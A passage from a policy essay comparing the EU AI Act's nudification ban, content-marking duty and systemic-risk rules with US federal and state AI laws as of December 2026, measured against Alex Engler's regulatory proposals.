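The ban covers open-source systems, but legislators made some allowance for them. A provider only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributes the system, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example. According to Koever, someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large corporations. Engler made a similar argument in 2022.

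The ban may still have a gap, because it applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model on its own as a component that becomes a system once somebody adds, for instance, a user interface. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that at least two nudification sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites' operators clearly provide a system, but it is much less certain whether the developer of a bare model has any duty under the ban.

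The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. A pupil who uses a tool at home to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude may be committing a crime under national law, but the ban is aimed at whoever supplies the tool.

### Marking and systemic risk

Engler's remaining point, detection after the fact, became a general duty under Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus gave providers four more months for systems already on the market, a period that ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

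For text, one way to do this is a statistical watermark like the one researchers at the University of Maryland proposed in January 2023. Before the model picks each token, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the software makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector that has the rule can count the green tokens. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The chance of it containing 140 or more is roughly one in 100 million.

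Watermarking needs a fairly long text, and paraphrasing weakens the watermark. The software that runs the model, not the model itself, also typically adds the watermark, so anyone with a copy of the model can leave it out. Engler foresaw this difficulty and doubted that detection would work well once there were many language models in many versions that users could adapt.

In December 2025, the Commission published a first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking, which responded to such weaknesses by combining several techniques, including metadata and invisible watermarks. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that following a code of this kind does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with Article 50(2).

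Marking helps most when the harm depends on deception, as with a fake news photo that a social network could label automatically. It does little for someone whose face appears in a pornographic image, which humiliates that person even if every viewer knows it is fake. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said on the day the ban took effect that removing such content afterwards, "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough".

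Article 55 comes closest to the general risk management that Engler proposed, but it covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, including with adversarial methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Open-source developers have the same duties.

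The safety chapter of the 2025 Code of Practice explains how developers can meet them. It requires developers always to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks. The everyday abuses that Engler described, such as a cloned voice in a fraudulent phone call or a harassment campaign against one person, could easily fall below the level of systemic risk. EU law has no equivalent of the nudification ban for these abuses, and the marking duty does not require a company to refuse anything.

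### AI Act or Digital Services Act?

Engler thought the AI Act was the wrong place for rules on malicious use, because it dealt mainly with AI in products and in decisions by companies and governments, whereas misuse raised the same questions as content moderation. He suggested amending the Digital Services Act instead, and said its enforcement provisions were also more relevant.

Research on nudification gives reasons to doubt that the DSA would have been enough. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Manipulated images of eight members were still online, and pages about 22 members placed a link to a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait. The researchers object that EU rules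 apply only after the harm, rely on victims to report it, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites, often based abroad. A ban on the tool itself can in principle apply before anyone makes an image, and to a provider of any size.

The DSA is still useful for controlling how people reach the tools. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission used it to send requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission asked how they had assessed the risk from nudification apps and what they were doing to stop people from finding or downloading them.

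Some products fall under both the AI Act and the DSA. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission supervises AI systems that are built into very large platforms or search engines, or that qualify as one. Under Recital 32, officials first look at the risk assessment, countermeasures and audit that the DSA already requires from the platform. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Authorities can use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees, and they must take account of earlier fines for the same conduct. A chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok in X, is the obvious candidate for this procedure.

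National authorities supervise most other systems, and some were not ready. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it, The Brussels Times reported. In Belgium, the necessary law had not yet come to a vote.

The EU's ban on AI nudification had limited results at first. Mantzarlis reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Only one, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine in the first days.

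The sites' main protection seemed to be a box or pop-up where users confirm that they have consent. Recital 12 calls for systems intended to make intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A tick from the person who uploads the photo does not demonstrate that consent.

Violations can be hard to prove. To avoid undressing a real person, Mantzarlis's team tested ten sites with a photorealistic image of someone who did not exist. None of the sites rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. But the ban protects identifiable people, so a site could claim that it would have blocked a photo of a real person. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either full insight into how the sites process uploads or a legally protected way to test them with donated photos of real people.

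## How do the rules adopted in the United States compare?

Near the end of the Brookings essay, Engler lists three gaps in US law that he considers more pressing than generative AI: algorithms in key socioeconomic decisions such as hiring and lending, online platforms, and data privacy. The two kinds of generative AI risk he describes overlap with these gaps. A language model that scores job applicants is an algorithm in a hiring decision, and disinformation and fake pornography often spread through platforms. Congress could therefore have dealt with much of what worried him without passing a law on generative AI.

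Two months later, in Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, he compared EU and US policy on eight kinds of AI. He entered "NA" in the US column for four of them, including generative AI and social media. He found only patchwork oversight of AI used in socioeconomic decisions. A 2019 executive order had required federal agencies to plan how they would regulate AI, but by December 2022 only five of 41 major agencies had done so, according to a Stanford report he cites. He considered only the health department's plan thorough.

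### More power for existing regulators

Engler proposed the Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification (CASC) to address the first gap. *Proposing the CASC* (Engler, 2023) introduced it on 31 August, and Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* gives the details. Congress would grant about 15 existing agencies two powers over algorithms in their own fields. The agencies could issue administrative subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence, to obtain data, code, models and interviews. They could also classify a category of algorithms as critical and set binding rules for its commercial use.

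For hiring, the agency would be the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). It might start with software that analyses CVs and issue subpoenas to study how companies build and use it. To classify the software, the EEOC would have to show that it could threaten people's access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services, that it affected enough people, and that it influenced a process the EEOC already regulated. Engler suggested a threshold of perhaps 500,000 US residents, or more than 25% of a specific group such as an occupation, counted across all companies' products.

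The commission would then go through the usual public rulemaking process. It could require companies to tell applicants about the software, let them correct wrong data, test it for accuracy and discrimination, or offer a human alternative. It could seek penalties in court from companies that broke the rules.

Engler wrote that, under current law, the EEOC could not directly enforce anti-discrimination law against a vendor for developing and selling a discriminatory tool. Under the proposed CASC, the agency could regulate the maker of a CV tool and subpoena its records, and perhaps those of the developer whose model the tool runs on. It could then combine those records to understand the whole system, which neither company can do alone, even if the companies told each other very little.

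Engler opposed a single AI agency for these decisions because their human and algorithmic parts are hard to separate. If a manager rejected an applicant after seeing an algorithm's score, the EEOC would oversee the manager and the AI agency would oversee the software. The new agency would also lack existing agencies' knowledge of hiring, lending or housing, and its workload would grow as companies automated more decisions. He was more open to a new agency for privacy or online platforms.

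The CASC covers generative AI only when a company uses it for one of these important decisions, so it would not apply to a scammer using a cloned voice. In an interview for FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation*, Engler said the approach should work for 40-year-old algorithms and for "whatever comes next".

Engler acknowledged that updating every civil rights and consumer protection law would be better, but thought this might be politically infeasible. The CASC's greatest weakness was that it would be slow. Engler cited a 2009 federal review of 16 rules, which took agencies four years on average to complete. At that pace, an agency that began a rule on the day he published the proposal would finish in August 2027, under a different president. MacCarthy (2023), a colleague of Engler's at Brookings, urged Congress in *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* to move the CASC to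 the top of its agenda, and added that privacy and platforms still needed their own laws. Congress has not adopted the CASC.

### Federal promises and federal law

Engler's condition was that the final system be regulated, but in the United States he could point only to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in October 2022. The blueprint listed principles such as protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative, but it was not binding. Engler found that no agency in any sector had the legal authority to enforce all of these principles. Companies did have to follow older laws. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required lenders to explain credit denials even when an AI system had made the decision.

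On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their models tested by staff and outsiders before release, protect model weights, publish the models' capabilities and limitations, and develop ways to mark generated content. These commitments were close to the risk management Engler had proposed five months earlier, but he wanted governments to require it.

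President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was partly binding. It required developers to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests if they trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It did not entitle downstream developers to the test results. Brookings' *How to systemically think about AI regulation* points out that federal agencies did not have to adopt the government's own technical frameworks for safe AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months.

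The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a binding law that Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. The law fits Engler's comparison between malicious use and content moderation, and it fills a small part of the gap in platform policy. But it applies after someone has made the image and, unlike the EU's ban on intimate-image systems, does not require makers of image generators to prevent such images.

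The most recent federal step is again voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was signed on 29 September 2026, and "super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that misses either date will not have broken the law. Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud services Engler had named among the businesses that might have to manage risk, are not among the six.

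Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act), but none had become law as of 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Colorado and information sharing

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required employers and other users of AI to run risk management programmes, assess the impact of their systems and review them every year, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Businesses objected, and the state never implemented it. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a law based on disclosure and consumer rights, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

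The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Its developer must tell each deployer what the software is for, what categories of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are, and how to monitor it and have a person review its output. The developer must also notify deployers of material updates. The law does not require the developer to share test results or give access to the model, and it protects trade secrets.

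These duties apply one step further down the value chain than the sharing Engler proposed. A company that sells a CV tool must give documentation to the employer, but it also needs information from the developer of the language model inside the tool. The law counts the maker of a component as a developer if it designed or marketed the component for such tools. But developers must give their documentation to deployers, and nothing clearly entitles the company selling the tool to any. That company must describe the training data only "to the extent known", so it may have little to pass on if the model developer has told it nothing. The EU's Article 25 explicitly requires a written agreement between the two companies.

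The Colorado law exempts general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for these decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using their output that way. This exemption encourages the kind of restriction Engler had asked for, but it also gives developers a reason to forbid the use on paper and not ask what their customers are doing. A component maker is also exempt from the developer's duties if it does not actually know that its product is part of a covered system.

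The rules on liability have the opposite effect. In a discrimination case under state law, courts must assign the developer and the deployer each their share of the fault. A contract generally cannot shift one company's share to the other, so a large developer usually cannot make a small customer pay for the developer's mistakes. A developer that may later have to defend how an employer used its tool has good reason to document the tool's limits.

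The change could be considerable for people affected by these decisions. A Colorado employer that uses such software and rejects an applicant will have to explain the software's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, let the applicant request a human review.

Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation before acting. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee. Engler had warned that agencies would need more staff and expertise to oversee algorithms. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations"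 while companies adapt. The Chamber wanted a delay of at least a year after the final rules were published, but the October draft kept the January date.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. They apply only when software replaces human judgement. If a recruiter understands a tool's score, weighs it against other information and has the authority to overrule it, the tool is outside California's rules but may still fall under Colorado's. Illinois's law on AI in employment took effect earlier, on 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. It prohibits employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination.

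### California, New York and risk management

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, report on each new model before release and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The law makes risk management mandatory rather than voluntary, although each company writes its own plan. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these developers.

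SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, a different kind of harm from the misuse Engler described. It defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. As with the EU's rules on systemic risk, everyday scams and harassment fall far below that level, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without addressing them.

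New York's RAISE Act is similar and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law requiring yearly independent audits, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). An outside audit could check whether a company follows its own plan, which California largely leaves to the company.

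California's content-marking law, SB 942, comes closer to addressing the everyday misuse in Engler's essay. AI Law Tracker gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users must put hidden markers in the images, video and audio they generate and offer a free tool for detecting them. The law doesn't cover text, which the EU's marking duty includes and which Engler expected to be hard to detect. A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a customer has disabled the function. This works less well for anonymous users with a downloaded model than for business customers.

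California's training-data law, AB 2013, is closer to information sharing and does little to manage misuse. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to publish a summary of their training data, stating among other things whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The maker of a CV tool can read the summary but probably won't learn from it whether the model was trained on the CVs the maker plans to use for testing. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law, but a court left it in place, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge* (2026).

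Minnesota's law goes further than any of these on one form of misuse. Since 1 August 2026, the state has banned AI "nudification" technology, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) calls it the first such law in the country. Like the EU's ban, it targets the tool and not just the published image. xAI sued on free speech grounds, and in September the court refused to block the law, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling leaves largely open whether the ban would survive a full First Amendment challenge.

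### The federal campaign against state laws

In April 2023, Engler noted that several states had introduced bills on algorithmic harms. He warned that these could lead to a dispute over whether a national law should replace state ones, as had happened with federal privacy legislation and delayed it. That dispute did follow, but Congress has not passed a national law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts to do so.

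xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Three days later, a judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. Colorado passed the law's replacement in May. The case was still pending in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

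The first part of that argument would also threaten the CASC. Engler wanted agencies to be able to require that hiring software not cause "disparate impact", the legal term for such unintentional differences. Even if Congress had passed his proposal, the agencies applying it would now answer to an administration that considers this kind of rule unconstitutional.

The campaign continued after Colorado changed course. In July, a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws still singled out the 2024 act (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August, the Justice Department supported xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Congress has not overridden the states, and Transformer reports that none of the three frontier AI bills would displace stronger state laws.

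The table lists the closest US rule to each of Engler's proposals and priorities as of early December 2026.

| Engler's proposal or priority | Closest US rule | Does it bind? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for algorithms in key decisions | Illinois's employment law; Colorado's SB 26-189; California's automated-decision rules | Yes, in those states | 1 January 2026 in Illinois; 1 January 2027 in the others |
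| Subpoena and rulemaking powers for federal agencies (CASC) | None | No | – |
| Online platform policy | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes, for intimate images | May 2025; platform duties from 19 May 2026 |
| Data privacy legislation | State laws such as California's Consumer Privacy Act | Yes, for companies it covers | 2020 |
| Information sharing along the value chain | Developer documentation under Colorado's SB 26-189 | Yes, mainly towards deployers | 1 January 2027 |
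| Risk management against misuse | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for the gravest risks | 1 January 2026; 1 January 2027 |
| Risk management, checked from outside | White House accord | No | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Detection of generated content | California's SB 942 | Yes, for images, video and audio | 2 August 2026 |
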